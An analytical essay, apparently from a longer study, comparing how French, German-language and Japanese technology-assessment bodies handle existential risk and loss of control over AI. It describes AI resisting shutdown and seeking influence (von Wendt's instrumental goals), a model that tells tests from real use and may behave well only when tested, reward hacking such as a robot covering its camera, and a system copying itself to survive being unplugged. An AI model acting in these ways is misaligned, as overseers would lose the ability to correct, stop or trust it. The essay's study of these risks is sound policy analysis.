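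The argument's most serious gap is that it considers only one route to existential risk, the singularity. The rapporteurs limit their conclusion to the existential risk "lié à la singularité" (linked to the singularity), but they drop that qualification in the heading above the argument, where the uncertainty of AGI seems to make existential risk in general less likely. Other routes don't require a singularity. A system could evade its overseers without being better than people at everything, since Bengio and colleagues' conditions for a loss of control don't include that. Someone could use a more limited system to help create a pandemic. People could also become permanently dependent on machines, as in the British example.

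Suppose that these routes together have a probability of 0.03, again an invented figure, and that they are independent of the first. The chance that at least one route leads to catastrophe is then

1 − (1 − 0.04) × (1 − 0.03) ≈ 0.069

If the other routes had a probability of 0.2, the total probability of existential catastrophe would be about 0.23, higher than that of the singularity. The rapporteurs' ranking holds for one way AI could destroy humanity, but it doesn't necessarily hold for all the ways combined.

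The chain is still useful because people tend to find a detailed story more convincing than a vague one, although every added detail makes it less likely. Multiplying the probabilities of each step is a sensible way to judge a future as detailed as the one in *Terminator*. A public body with limited time can also reasonably give more of it to fraud and fake videos, which already do harm. The rapporteurs accept that the worries of AI specialists justify examining their arguments, but they introduce existential risk as something nobody can say with certainty exists. Certainty is an odd standard for a risk, since people insure a house because they don't know whether it will burn down.

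### Do the people who warn have something to sell?

The second argument comes from Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, a computer science professor whom the rapporteurs interviewed. According to the Sénat report, he accuses the web giants of a "double discours" (double talk) because they warn of the dangers of AI and then sell technology that is supposed to protect people from it. He calls this "charité ensorcelée" (bewitched charity). Musk is the obvious example. He has funded research into existential risk and signed the 2023 letter, and his company Neuralink makes brain implants meant to keep people competitive with AI. In October 2024 he told a congress of neurosurgeons that the implant should eventually cost about as much as a phone or a smartwatch, and that a robot could fit it in ten minutes. Alexandre, drawing on a biography of Musk, pointed to another possible motive, which is that a moratorium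 would give Musk's own AI company time to catch up.

The rapporteurs connect this to transhumanism, a movement to improve human beings through technology, perhaps to the point of immortality. Bostrom co-founded its world association in 1998. The rapporteurs consider the choice between a moratorium and enhancement a false one that leads people towards enhancement, and they suspect that techno-pessimism is sometimes a front for the movement.

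Ganascia's argument is strongest if nobody is lying. A company that sells both AI and a remedy for it gains when people fear AI, whether or not the fear is justified. A company that has fallen behind gains if its rivals stop. Money then goes to researchers who are sincerely worried, and their views reach people more easily than those of colleagues who are not. A member of parliament may hear the same warning from a billionaire, from an institute the billionaire helped to fund and from scientists who signed the institute's letter, and mistake one source for three. The campaigners also know how to use publicity. Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, told OPECST's rapporteurs in 2017 that "nous avons bien utilisé Stephen Hawking" (we made good use of Stephen Hawking) for an earlier open letter, and that the operation had been a success.

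None of this shows whether the danger is real, since a company can exaggerate a real danger to sell its product. The rapporteurs also move from rejecting transhumanism as a response to existential risk to doubting the risk itself. They write that nothing rationally justifies siding with transhumanism because of a very hypothetical existential risk. Many people who worry about that risk would also reject transhumanism, because they want safety research or regulation and have no interest in implants. Ganascia's other example doesn't fit very well either. He cites IBM, which gave up facial recognition research on ethical grounds and then signed a contract to develop the technology for the United Kingdom. That is a reason to distrust a company that promises restraint, but IBM's promise was not a warning about its own product.

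Ganascia's defenders can reasonably reply that members of parliament can't check most technical arguments themselves and have to rely on witnesses, so they need to know why a witness is speaking. To see how much motive matters, suppose a legislator thinks there is a 10% chance that a danger is real. An honest expert would have an 80% chance of warning about it if it were real and a 20% chance if it were not. After hearing that expert's warning, the legislator should raise the estimate to about 31%. A seller who profits from fear would have an 80% chance of giving the warning in either case. The estimate should then stay at 10%, because a warning that is equally likely either way is not evidence of danger or of safety.

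The test also has to apply to every witness. LeCun worked for a company building AI when he told the rapporteurs that AI's critics were worrying about the wrong things. The rapporteurs cite Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz for the view that progress was slowing, and both are venture capitalists with large technology investments. Bengio, whom the rapporteurs describe as the most cited AI researcher in the world, wants public regulation, and Ganascia's criticism applies to him much less than to Musk. If the rapporteurs had discounted each witness's testimony according to his interests, Bengio's would have carried more weight in their conclusions.

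Two events in September 2026 bear on the argument. Euronews' *Le chef des droits de l'ONU alerte* (2026) reported that the UN's human rights chief, who has no implants or models to sell, had warned that AI threatens humanity's existence. A week later, according to Euronews' *Les géants de l'IA appellent à freiner par crainte d'une dérive* (2026), AI companies themselves called for a slowdown. Ganascia could see this as more double talk, since the leading company has little to lose if everybody slows down together. A company can call for a slowdown without sacrificing anything, but one that gave up substantial revenue or its lead without waiting for its competitors would be evidence against his view.

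The rapporteurs also complain that the techno-pessimists anthropomorphise AI, imagining that it could overtake and threaten people as a rival would. Some do, but the coin-collecting agent that Bengio and colleagues describe went wrong without any human-like ambition. A better example is in the rapporteurs' own report, which describes how Anthropic's Claude 3 remarked unprompted during a test in 2024 that it was probably being tested. The rapporteurs present this as a sign of growing ability and put the word "conscient" (aware) in quotation marks. Whether the model was aware of anything matters less than whether it could tell a test from real use. A model that can do so may behave well only in the test, which is a problem whether or not one believes in the singularity.

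### From demystifying AI to testing it

Much of this assessment goes back to OPECST's 2017 report. Its rapporteurs met Bostrom and Russell, and their third recommendation was to demystify AI. The 2024 rapporteurs repeat this recommendation in order to protect citizens from transhumanism and from pessimism without scientific foundations. French citizens do not seem reassured. *Une majorité de Français voit un risque réel de destruction de l'humanité* (Loupia, 2026) describes a survey for Politico in which 62.3% of French respondents saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI would destroy humanity. Of the six Western countries surveyed, only Germany and Spain had markedly lower figures. The survey does not measure how large the danger is, but it shows that the worry is not confined to transhumanists.

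The office returned to the subject in a hearing on 2 April 2026 (OPECST, *Audition publique sur « Où va l’IA ? »*, 2026). Its president, the senator Stéphane Piednoir, opened by noting that the 2024 report had foreseen some developments, but that others were arriving "plus vite que nous ne l'imaginions" (faster than we imagined). Sabatou, one of the 2024 rapporteurs, recalled that LeCun had expected progress to hit a layer of granite, while Bengio had thought AGI might come very soon. Sabatou added that most performance tests now showed exponential progress, and asked the witnesses whether it would level off.

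Speakers at the OPECST hearing disagreed about how capable language models had become. Patrick Pérez, who runs the research laboratory Kyutai, said that in some fields the models had gone from primary school to university level in a year. Jean-Frédéric Gerbeau of Inria, the national computer science institute, said that in mathematics they had gone from the level of a student to that of a researcher in the same period. The 2024 report had already credited a version of GPT-4 with a researcher's level, based on one test and a remark by the test's creator. It therefore overestimated the models of the day and was too cautious about later progress. Laurent Simon, a computer scientist at Bordeaux, denied that the new "reasoning" models reason at all, comparing them to a novelist who writes out a character's thoughts. The philosopher Daniel Andler warned that some fundamental obstacles had never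 been overcome.

What a model can do matters more for the chain than whether it reasons in Simon's sense. Piednoir hoped in April that AI might help to prove very old conjectures, and AI systems settled famous open problems that autumn. This raises the first number in the chain by more than Simon's objection lowers it. Piednoir gave no new estimate of existential risk in opening the hearing, but the office's admission that it underestimated the speed of progress weakens its own reason for thinking AGI remote.

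Speakers at the hearing also raised dangers that do not depend on the singularity. Raja Chatila, a roboticist on the office's scientific council, noted that people invoke human control as the answer to AI's errors and asked whether such control would always be possible. Gerbeau said that AI agents raise questions about loss of control. Arthur Grimonpont, of the French AI safety centre CeSIA, told the OPECST members that advances regularly exceed the best experts' forecasts. He described four risks that EU law treats as systemic: manipulation of information, biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and the worrying abilities and tendencies that the most advanced models are developing. OPECST had linked fears of this last kind to science fiction in 2024; Grimonpont based his account of them on the International AI Safety Report.

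By then the state had begun to test models itself. In January 2025 the government announced INESIA, a national institute for the evaluation and security of AI. It brings together staff of the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, Inria, the national measurement laboratory and a digital regulation unit. The prime minister's defence and security secretariat and the economy ministry's enterprise directorate lead it jointly. ANSSI's *Retour sur la journée scientifique de l'INESIA* describes the work the institute presented on 7 December 2026. Three lines of work measure how far models can help to attack a computer system, how much sensitive biological and chemical knowledge they reveal, and how they respond to competing narratives in public debate. A fourth concerns AI agents. The first three resemble subjects on Grimonpont's list of four, which has worrying tendencies instead of agents.

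Existential risk would fall under INESIA's work on agents, but the public description doesn't make clear whether INESIA tests agents for a tendency to evade their overseers or only for their usefulness to hackers. ANSSI gives this work the same one-line summary as the work on cybersecurity, which looks like a copying error. All four lines of work are officially meant to adapt the state's response to AI's risks for national security. Other French advice deals with harms closer to daily life. A report by a commission of France's council on AI and digital affairs, on the Élysée's website, opens with a chapter on people who let AI think for them or grow attached to it, and on the dangers for minors.

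Events in the autumn of 2026 suggest that the French executive now takes AI more seriously as a security matter. *Emmanuel Macron place l’IA au rang du nucléaire et de l’espace* (Loupia, 2026) reports that the president devoted an entire defence council to AI on 14 October. However, it adds that the National Assembly had still not debated in full session the cybersecurity law that would impose security duties on companies, almost two years after the EU's deadline. Macron also invited European researchers and industrialists to a meeting on AI safety at the Élysée on 9 November (Intelligence Online, *Raout élyséen sur la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle*, 2026). Inria has started a €13.5 million research programme on evaluating the safety and reliability of AI systems (LaLIST, *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l’IA*, 2026).

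Testing of this kind avoids much of the 2024 argument. An evaluator can test a model on pathogens without deciding whether AGI will arrive or whether Musk is sincere. But Gerbeau told OPECST's members in April that evaluating models and their safety was still a very open subject, and that researchers were "très loin du compte" (nowhere near where they need to be) on guarantees for models' behaviour. INESIA's plans for 2027 begin with better evaluation methods.

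## Uncertain futures: German-language technology assessment

The French rapporteurs ranked three future events by likelihood. Technology assessors in Germany and Austria rarely do this, because they doubt that anyone knows enough about the distant future to rank its dangers. This doubt is reasonable, but it has led them to study how people talk about catastrophic AI much more closely than whether it could happen.

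### The Austrian parliament's note

Austria's parliament has had a two-page briefing on existential risks from AI since May 2018, ITA-AIT's *Existenzielle Risiken von Künstlicher Intelligenz* (2018). ITA and the AIT Austrian Institute of Technology wrote it and updated it in November 2022. The briefing opens with the victories of Google's AlphaGo over the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 and of the program Libratus over four of the world's best poker players a year later. The poker victory was a surprise because people credit good poker players with intuition and psychological skill.

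ITA-AIT then list three open questions: what AI systems will be able to do in a few years, which goals they will pursue, and how this will affect people and society. The first two correspond to capabilities and propensities, two of the three conditions that Bengio and colleagues set for a loss of control. Their third condition is how much access people give the system, whereas ITA-AIT's third question is about the effects on people.

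ITA-AIT also explain why the answers are hard to foresee. Deep learning systems form their own concepts and models of the world from enormous datasets. Because data and computing power are growing exponentially, within a few years these systems could learn so fast and in such complex ways that "individuelle und politische Kontrolle" (individual and political control) appears impossible. ITA-AIT add researcher Ilkka Tuomi's idea of "ontological expansion", in which an AI may come to model the world in ways quite unlike ours and then act on equally unfamiliar strategies.

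ITA-AIT use the words "existential risk" only in the title and never mention extinction. They observe that writers in newspaper culture pages ask what is distinctively human about human intelligence, but they write that the relevant political question is how to steer processes when nobody can calculate what AI will be able to do.

This approach has some merit. The French calculation only works if somebody can list the steps to disaster in advance, and if Tuomi is right, any such list will leave out routes that nobody has thought of. Members of parliament could also start steering without first settling whether AGI will arrive. But ITA-AIT don't say what steering would involve. If political control of finished systems may become impossible, parliament presumably has to act earlier, while companies are deciding what to build, but ITA-AIT don't draw that conclusion. The update did little to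 improve the note. Its latest example of progress is still the poker program, although the update dates from the month in which OpenAI released ChatGPT.

### Visions of the future as statements about the present

The philosopher Armin Grunwald has worked out what an assessor can do when forecasts fail. He has headed ITAS, the Karlsruhe institute that runs TAB, since 1999, and TAB itself since 2002. His paper *Shaping the present by creating and reflecting futures* starts from Augustine's remark that the past and the future exist only in the present, as memory and expectation. People write a scenario for 2050 using today's knowledge, values and guesses. Grunwald borrows the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's distinction between "present futures", the images of the future that people have now, and "future presents", the situations that will come about. Researchers can study only present futures.

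An assessor can separate such an image into its ingredients: established knowledge, estimates that current knowledge supports, value judgements, the assumption that everything else stays the same, unsupported suppositions and perhaps pure imagination. The assessor then asks who combined them and why. Grunwald calls this hermeneutic technology assessment, after the interpretation of texts. Mehnert and Grunwald (2024), in *Hermeneutic technology assessment*, describe it as a correction and extension of the classical approach, which tries to determine a technology's consequences.

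Grunwald thinks highly speculative visions are worth discussing because they have effects whether or not they come true, though some of his colleagues thought this a waste of effort. The engineer Eric Drexler imagined a machine that would build objects atom by atom. Scientists showed that it could not work, but the idea still influenced the American government's funding of nanotechnology. Germany spent about seven billion marks on a fast breeder reactor in Kalkar, which was supposed to provide almost endless energy. Builders finished it in 1987, after the Chernobyl disaster had turned the public against nuclear power, and it never produced electricity.

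A warning can also help prevent the disaster it describes. In 1962 Rachel Carson warned of a world without birds, which was avoided partly because her book led to a ban on the pesticide that threatened them. A failed prediction of disaster is therefore not always evidence against the person who made it.

Grunwald acknowledges that interpreting pictures of the future "hardly tells us anything" about the time to come and much more about ourselves. In his own example, Drexler's motives and metaphors could explain why the machine fascinated people, but it took physics and chemistry to show that it was impossible. Interpretation can likewise show why people fear an AI that escapes control and expose weak assumptions in their arguments, but it can't show that the AI would stay under control.

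### Eighty-one papers on AI out of control

In *AI going rogue?*, the ITAS researchers Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) applied this kind of analysis to existential risk. They wanted to find the assumptions that authors make without defending them. On 27 September 2024 they searched the academic databases Scopus and Web of Science and found 233 entries on AI and existential or catastrophic risk, or on rogue or uncontrollable AI. They removed 45 duplicates, read the other 188 abstracts and kept 110 papers, then dropped 29 more as unsuitable, which left 81. At least two of them read each remaining paper and recorded how it defined AI and risk, how it dealt with time and probability, and what it said about the material and social conditions for such an AI.

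Many authors assume that a dangerous AI would be conscious. Harvey stipulates that AI will develop motivations as it becomes aware of its own mortality, and Saavedra-Rivano divides history into before and after machines become self-conscious. Bareis and colleagues object that these authors treat consciousness as the natural result of better algorithms, which philosophers and neuroscientists have disputed for decades. The objection is right, and AI's achievements since then haven't settled the dispute. But a loss of control doesn't require consciousness, so dropping the assumption mostly improves the argument.

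A second habit is to treat AI as humanity's rival and compare the two using games and standard tests. The reviewers point out that success on a narrow test is weak evidence of general ability. The Austrian note makes this mistake when it moves from AI's success at chess, Go and poker to systems beyond political control. The criticism was stronger in 2024 than it is now, because more of the evidence now comes from paid work, such as the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. But it may still apply to mathematics, where AI has done best, since mathematics is arguably also a closed domain with clear rules.

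Turchin gives a 5% probability of AGI within a few years and assumes that human-level AI will be an existential risk as soon as it exists. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that AI agents built on language models could reduce the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AGI to about 0.05%. Bareis and colleagues think such figures lend an "aura" of objectivity to guesswork and imply a duty to act. Surveys of AI researchers support this criticism, since the answers depended heavily on how the question was phrased. But the reviewers need estimates too, because calling a future implausible gives it a low probability without saying how low, which makes the claim harder to check.

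Some of the papers describe a sudden loss of control. Torres writes that AGI could be a "momentary flash" between today's systems and a superintelligence. This has not happened so far, and progress has been very fast but in measurable steps. Slower progress is not necessarily safe. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) distinguishes sudden, "decisive" catastrophes from "accumulative" ones, in which smaller harms converge and wear down a society's resilience until some event triggers an irreversible collapse. Much of the reviewers' criticism doesn't apply to the accumulative version, because it is about social conditions from the start.

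The finding that has held up best is that almost none of the papers discusses the chips, data centres, investment and politics on which AI depends. Thorstad is an exception. He argues that growth in machine intelligence will run into physical limits, citing slower progress in hardware and diminishing returns to research. This is a good reason to distrust scenarios in which an AI improves itself without end, but a weaker reason to expect that AI will stay under control, because the limits might take effect only after systems have become dangerous. There is also some evidence against his point about research, such as Jaffe and Sherburn's experiment, in which a model used computing power more efficiently than human experts. Dependence on chips and data centres could help governments by giving them something physical to regulate, which would be a useful subject for a technology assessment.

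Bareis and colleagues go beyond their evidence when they conclude that the futures in these papers are speculative "wishful worries" rather than plausible developments that policymakers must treat as a priority. They say themselves that such futures can be neither proved nor disproved. A paper that ignores electricity supply is incomplete, but that omission doesn't show that electricity will run short in time to prevent the future it describes. Much as Ganascia did in France, they also ask who gains from the warnings, but they group together people who want opposite things. They say that Marc Andreessen helped to bring the existential-risk agenda into American policy, yet they also call him an accelerationist, which means someone who wants AI to advance faster.

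The choice of databases also limits the review. The reviewers acknowledge that critical scholars seem to publish elsewhere. Many of the engineers who study how AI systems misbehave also publish elsewhere, often releasing their work first as preprints or company reports. The review therefore assesses one academic literature fairly up to September 2024, but it is a rather poor test of the case for worrying about AI.

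### A novelist's case for taking it seriously

Reinhard Heil, one of the three reviewers, had already discussed a better version of the argument in print. In March 2024 TATuP, a journal of technology assessment, published *Künstliche Intelligenz außer Kontrolle?* ("Artificial intelligence out of control?"), his interview with Karl von Wendt, who took a doctorate on AI in 1988, founded several start-ups and writes novels about AI risk under the name Karl Olsberg. Von Wendt begins by defining an uncontrollable AI as one that makes decisions automatically and can thwart or get around everything people do to correct or stop those decisions. It might do this by being more intelligent than people, or by spreading through technical infrastructure like a virus.

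Von Wendt's reasoning comes from economics, where it applies to anyone who hires someone else to do a job. People who have a house built find it hard to get exactly what they asked for. They may not explain what they want well, the contractor may want to do as little as possible for the money, and defects may only appear years later. Von Wendt argues that each of these problems gets worse with AI, because people understand it less well than they understand a builder and can't take it to court.

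Von Wendt next describes what he calls instrumental goals. A system that pursues a goal and can include itself in its plans has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it couldn't reach the goal if it were. It has the same reason to gain influence and to prevent anyone from changing its goal. This holds for almost any goal, including harmless ones, and it conflicts with people's wish to stay in charge. The system doesn't need consciousness, malice or even general intelligence. Von Wendt says it might be unable to fry an egg, as long as it could plan and was extremely good at manipulating people or machines.

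The ITAS review ends with a checklist for spotting dubious arguments about existential risk, and von Wendt does fairly well on it. He doesn't rely on consciousness or calculate a probability, and he thinks that human ability is a misleading yardstick for AI. He discusses competition between companies, though not whether chips and electricity would allow what he fears. He does worse on personal interest, since he sells novels on the subject, and on timing. He feared that the critical phase could begin before 2030, citing the pace of events and Bengio's decision to shorten his forecast for AGI from 20–50 years to 5–20.

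Von Wendt also leaves a gap between his claim that an AI is very unlikely to do *exactly* what people want and his conclusion that the result would probably be incompatible with their wishes, and often with their survival. Builders rarely do exactly what their clients want, yet most houses are fine to live in. He could reply that a client can dismiss a bad builder halfway through the job, while the system he describes would not let anyone stop it. The argument would then depend on whether real systems resist correction, which researchers can test. In 2024 he conceded that models such as GPT-4 did not make and pursue long-term plans, but this is less reassuring now that teams of AI agents can work on a single mathematical problem for days. Such persistence is one of the abilities his argument requires, though it does not show that the agents would resist being stopped.

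Von Wendt would hold back general AI systems until people know how to control them, so he supports a moratorium. He would put the money into specialised systems instead, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. He also asks for research into the necessary and sufficient conditions for an AI to become uncontrollable, so that governments could draw red lines. A parliamentary office could commission such research without taking a view on whether the danger is likely.

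When von Wendt complained that Germany hardly took the risks seriously, Heil objected that technology assessors, the German Ethics Council and campaign groups had all studied the risks of AI in depth. But he agreed that uncontrollable AI received less attention than other risks.

### What the offices chose to study

In its review of 2023, TAB describes eight completed projects, on subjects from sustainable cooling to internet voting, and two short studies, one on nuclear fusion and one on ChatGPT. The research committee ordered the ChatGPT report at the beginning of February 2023 and allowed two months for it. TAB was to examine the technical, social and ethical effects of ChatGPT and similar systems, with a focus on schools, universities and vocational training. The committee was responsible for education as well as research, which helps explain this focus. TAB presented the results at a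 public committee session on 26 April. This was unusually quick for a parliamentary study, and the experience encouraged TAB to adopt a regular short format.

TAB (2026) covers the next two years, in which TAB completed eight large projects and six short studies and wrote 18 brief profiles of new trends. AI comes up often, in profiles on its use in football, the creative industries and the treatment of rare cancers, in a short study of deepfakes, and in continuing or new projects on education and local electricity systems. Two items come closer to catastrophic risk. One is a profile of "large action models", AI agents that carry out tasks in other software on their own, which TAB connects with data protection, trust and regulation. The other is a new project on misuse, which examines whether AI and biotechnology could help biological weapons spread.

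These lists cover every study TAB finished, continued or took on from 2023 to 2025. None is devoted to loss of control, though individual reports may discuss it.

TAB does study uncertain and distant subjects. It concluded from a study of fusion that no relevant contribution to the energy transition was in sight, and it has experts write scenarios that reach to 2050. Its closest precedent is a study of gene drives, a technique for spreading a genetic change through a wild population. Gene drives involve considerable uncertainty, and their environmental effects may be irreversible. TAB concluded that controllable systems, sound risk testing and clear conditions for approval were central. One could ask almost the same questions about AI agents.

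*Foresight und Technikfolgenabschätzung* (Fischer, Frey et al., 2026) presents the Austrian parliament with six new topics and twelve updated ones, none of them on existential risk. The AI topics include generative AI and democracy, the loss of skills at work, artificial companions for lonely people, and autonomous laboratories.

Eight years after the 2018 note, the subject does appear on the last page, but only in a recommendation of another office's study. The team went through 67 recent publications by other parliamentary offices and recommended twelve to the Austrian parliament, chosen partly because Austria had no specific studies of its own on those subjects. The final entry is a Norwegian study from December 2025, *Superintelligence, Power and Human Rights*.

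### Do parliaments set the agenda?

The obvious explanation is that these offices study what their parliaments ask for. Grunwald defends this arrangement in an interview with a colleague (Grunwald and Frigo 2026, in *Technology Assessment and Ethics of Technology*). He points out that the Bundestag decides what TAB studies, but TAB's researchers decide how to study it, and the contract between the two guarantees the researchers' scientific autonomy. TAB then gives parliament a set of options without recommending one.

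By July 2024 members of the Bundestag had picked twelve new topics for TAB's larger studies from proposals by committees and parliamentary groups, enough to fill its programme into 2026. With only twelve places, a study of loss of control would have displaced another topic. Bareis and colleagues similarly regard public attention as limited. *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of objection the Distraction Argument and treats it as one of three common arguments that need careful reconstruction. But a new TAB study need not displace work on the present harms of AI, since it could take the place of a topic such as rare earths or digital models of cities, which are in the same programme.

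The explanation works less well for TAB's short profiles. In 2023 TAB's own staff sketched 36 topics and chose ten, including the metaverse, cycling and hypersonic weapons. They judged the topics by their relevance to public debate and by whether they might require legislation. Uncontrollable AI would easily have met the first criterion, because the open letter calling for a pause in AI development came out that year.

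This explanation hardly works for Austria, where experts choose the topics. Fischer and colleagues describe how a team from ITA and ITAS draws up a list, compares it with parliament's agenda for the next 6 to 18 months, and settles on six topics at a workshop. The team looks for realistic developments about a decade away that concern Austria in particular and fall within parliament's powers. Human extinction does poorly on the Austrian criterion because it would not affect Austria more than other countries, but the same is true of the overcrowding of Earth's orbit, which is one of the six topics. The criteria even give weight to problems that others have not yet noticed but that will foreseeably need political action.

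The institutes also had expertise and public money. In *Uncontrollable artificial intelligence*, a project that ran from 2024 to 2025, ITAS examined whether AI could escape control and threaten humanity. The review and the von Wendt interview were both part of this project. ITAS also planned to interview experts and run a Delphi survey, in which experts answer several rounds of questions and can revise their views after seeing the group's answers. The federal research ministry paid for the project, so the German state commissioned work on the question, though not for its parliament.

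That leaves the assessors' own judgement as a likely part of the explanation. The ITAS review appeared too late to have influenced most of these choices, but it suggests what some people at the institute thought. ITAS runs TAB and also helps to select the Austrian topics, so the two parliaments rely partly on the same advisers. The absence of loss of control from both lists is therefore weaker evidence than it seems.

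Grunwald and Frigo also discuss the effects of choosing a topic, which complicate the appeal to parliament's agenda. Grunwald says that the choice can have an effect in itself, and that TAB's study of a long power failure had one before its results were published. If so, leaving a topic out has effects too. Members of parliament are less likely to ask about a danger that their advisers never raise, and the advisers can then say that parliament did not ask. Austria's parliament could find out cheaply whether the subject deserves more attention by commissioning a short version of the Norwegian study, adapted to Austrian conditions.

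## Loss of control: Japan's early reports and the meanings of control

The German and Austrian parliamentary offices have given little attention to loss of control, but a panel advising Japan's communications ministry put it on a list of risks in April 2016, the month after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. Over the next fifteen months, the panel and its successor shifted their focus from superintelligence to hijacked robots, and then to voluntary guidelines for developers. "Control" has several meanings in these texts and further meanings in European ones, so a government can keep control in one sense while losing it in another.

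### Ten risks in four stages

The ministry set up the panel, whose name means roughly "study council on AI networking", in February 2016, with engineers, philosophers, lawyers and economists as members. Its interim report, ＡＩネットワーク化検討会議's *ＡＩネットワーク化が拓く智連社会（ＷＩＮＳ）* (2016), is about what happens as AI systems connect to one another. The panel expects four stages. In the first, each AI system helps people on its own. In the second, the systems form networks that coordinate whole areas of society. In the third, they extend human abilities, partly through links to the brain. In the fourth, they surround people like air, and almost nobody can do without them.

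The panel lists ten kinds of risk in two classes. Four are functional risks, in which a system doesn't work as people expect: security, network failures, opacity and loss of control. The other six affect legal rights and institutions: accidents, crime, consumer interests, privacy, human dignity and autonomy, and democracy and government. The panel therefore classes loss of control roughly as Bengio and colleagues did ten years later, as a kind of malfunction, although its functional class also includes cyberattacks on AI systems.

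*ＡＩネットワーク化が拓く智連社会（ＷＩＮＳ）* (2016), an overview that the ministry's research institute (総務省情報通信政策研究所) published the same day, describes two forms of 制御喪失 (*seigyo sōshitsu*, loss of control). A networked AI system could run wild, or superintelligence or the singularity could arrive. Either way, human control becomes "困難化ないし不可能化" (difficult or impossible). "Difficult" is a much weaker condition than the International AI Safety Report's "extremely costly". Read literally, the definition covers a robot that takes a few hours to bring under control as well as the end of human authority.

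The panel expected loss of control only in the fourth stage. It classed this as an uncertain risk, meaning that nobody can estimate its probability or scale, whereas it considered accidents with self-driving cars predictable. In a footnote, it cited German administrative law, which traditionally distinguishes a danger, which is probable enough to justify police action, from a risk, which is less probable or less certain, and from a residual risk, which people have to accept.

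German and Austrian technology assessors share this doubt, but the Japanese panel drew a more practical conclusion from it. The panel thought the government should write several scenarios for the uncertain risks, prepare to respond quickly and revise its judgements as knowledge grew. It also considered the precautionary principle, under which a state may act against serious or irreversible harm before the science is settled, and the objection that preventing one risk can create another.

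None of this depended on expecting human-level AI soon. An earlier study group had reported to the ministry in 2015 that most of its members did not expect a machine to match people by 2045, if matching them includes having a body and a social life. The group thought AI could surpass people in the longer term. The Japanese panel expected a delay of at least thirty years and still asked what to do, whereas the Spanish foresight office treated a long delay as a reason not to address the subject.

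Its answer was a set of principles for AI research, including 制御可能性 (controllability). The panel took two kinds of safeguard from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Control of capability limits what a system can do, for example by restricting its access to networks or fitting an emergency stop. Control of motivation shapes what it tries to do, through its rules, its goals and the rewards that train it. Capability controls work even on a system with bad goals as long as the barriers hold, but motivation matters more once a system can get round them. The panel treated Bostrom as a technical source, whereas French rapporteurs would later present him as a leading techno-pessimist.

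### Twenty scenarios about robots

In June the panel tried out its scenario method. ＡＩネットワーク化検討会議's *ＡＩネットワーク化の影響とリスク* (2016) contains two robot scenarios for each of the ten kinds of risk. According to a draft of its report, the panel chose robots because they are physical objects, which makes it fairly easy to imagine how people will use them and what could go wrong. Each scenario has a stage, a likelihood, a scale of harm and a list of countermeasures.

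The first scenario for loss of control begins when someone takes over a robot's firmware, the built-in software that runs it, or installs an improper update. The robot then behaves unexpectedly, and its owner can't control it. Its work stops, and nothing can easily replace the robot until it is running again. The failure may also spread, causing other robots to go out of control or shut down. The panel thought this could happen in the first stage, with low likelihood and large harm.

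The countermeasures follow the same order. Before an incident, someone should assess how dangerous a hijacked robot would be and look for weaknesses in the update process. If a robot runs wild, its operators should disconnect it from the network, stop or restart it, and then restore it to service. Afterwards they should share information about the incident and explain what they did.

The second scenario concerns a car that drives itself but relies on the driver to take over in an emergency. The system fails, and the driver can't step in, perhaps because he is out of practice. The panel rated both the likelihood and the harm as medium and placed the scenario in the 2020s. The main remedy it proposed was tests and courses to keep drivers' skills up.

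The panel learned from these exercises that it had been wrong about timing, because small, local losses of control could occur in the first stage and so needed attention soon. The panel also found that failures could spread from robot to robot, so somebody has to watch the whole network. Loss of control appears as a knock-on effect in six of the other eighteen scenarios, including two about network faults and two about opacity.

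The finding is useful, but it depends on a different meaning of loss of control. A hijacked robot is under the hijacker's control, and most English-language writers would call this a security breach or misuse. In the car example, people lose a skill. Neither machine resists its operators, which is why unplugging the robot works. A system that had already copied itself to another computer would survive being unplugged, and the panel has no countermeasure for that.

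The panel's closest scenario to the superintelligence in its own definition appears under democracy. In it, discarded robots band together and demand the vote. The panel rated this unlikely and proposed a register to prevent "stray robots", as well as limits, set in advance, on developing AI that might rebel. The limits are among the most restrictive measures in the exercise, but the panel attached them to its most fanciful scenario. A legislator who found stray robots silly would probably dismiss the limits too, although one could make a serious case for them on other grounds.

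The choice of robots made this more likely. In April the panel had warned that non-experts overestimate risks they can easily picture, but in June it chose its examples because they were easy to picture. Such examples were sensible for a first trial, and the panel stressed that others should extend the list. But it gave the least attention to the most uncertain risk, even though the scenarios were supposed to help with uncertain risks.

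### From ensuring control to bearing it in mind

Japan took the principles to other governments almost immediately. At the G7 communications ministers' meeting in Takamatsu in April 2016, Sanae Takaichi, then the responsible minister and later prime minister, proposed international discussion of them. The English handout, the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Proposal of Discussion toward Formulation of AI R&D Guideline*, uses the OECD's guidelines on privacy and security as its model. Tsuchiya (2018) reports that the other countries agreed to her proposal.

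The panel's successor, ＡＩネットワーク社会推進会議, turned the principles into *国際的な議論のためのＡＩ開発ガイドライン案* (2017), draft guidelines on AI development for international discussion. The purpose section lists opacity and loss of control as risks to reduce. However, the controllability principle is weaker than the 2016 version, which aimed to "ensure" (確保) human control over AI systems. Under the 2017 principle, developers only "pay attention to" (留意) controllability, and the word "human" no longer appears. According to the explanation, either people or "信頼できる他のＡＩ" (other trustworthy AI) may supervise a system, and only as far as the technology allows. The drafters considered binding rules inappropriate for a technology that was still developing.

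The 2017 text is stronger on technical matters. A footnote warns of reward hacking, in which a system formally achieves its goal while acting against its developer's intention. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no dirt could cover its own camera. The footnote cites a 2016 paper whose first author, Dario Amodei, now runs Anthropic. Reward hacking requires no attacker, rebellion or superintelligence, and its inclusion brings the guidelines closer to present-day safety research than any of the robot scenarios do. The guidelines also define AI broadly enough to include future AGI.

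Out of respect for academic freedom, the guidelines leave out one important area, development in closed spaces such as laboratories and secure test environments. They apply only once developers connect a system to a network. This is reasonable if the laboratory really is closed. With a very capable system, though, whether the laboratory can contain it is itself a question about control, and the guidelines leave that question to the developer.

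Attention then spread from developers to users. The Conference toward AI Network Society's *Draft AI Utilization Principles* (2018) argues that systems may keep changing as they learn in use, so developers can't deal with everything in advance. That is true, but a hospital that buys an AI system has much less chance of correcting the system's goals than the company that trained it.

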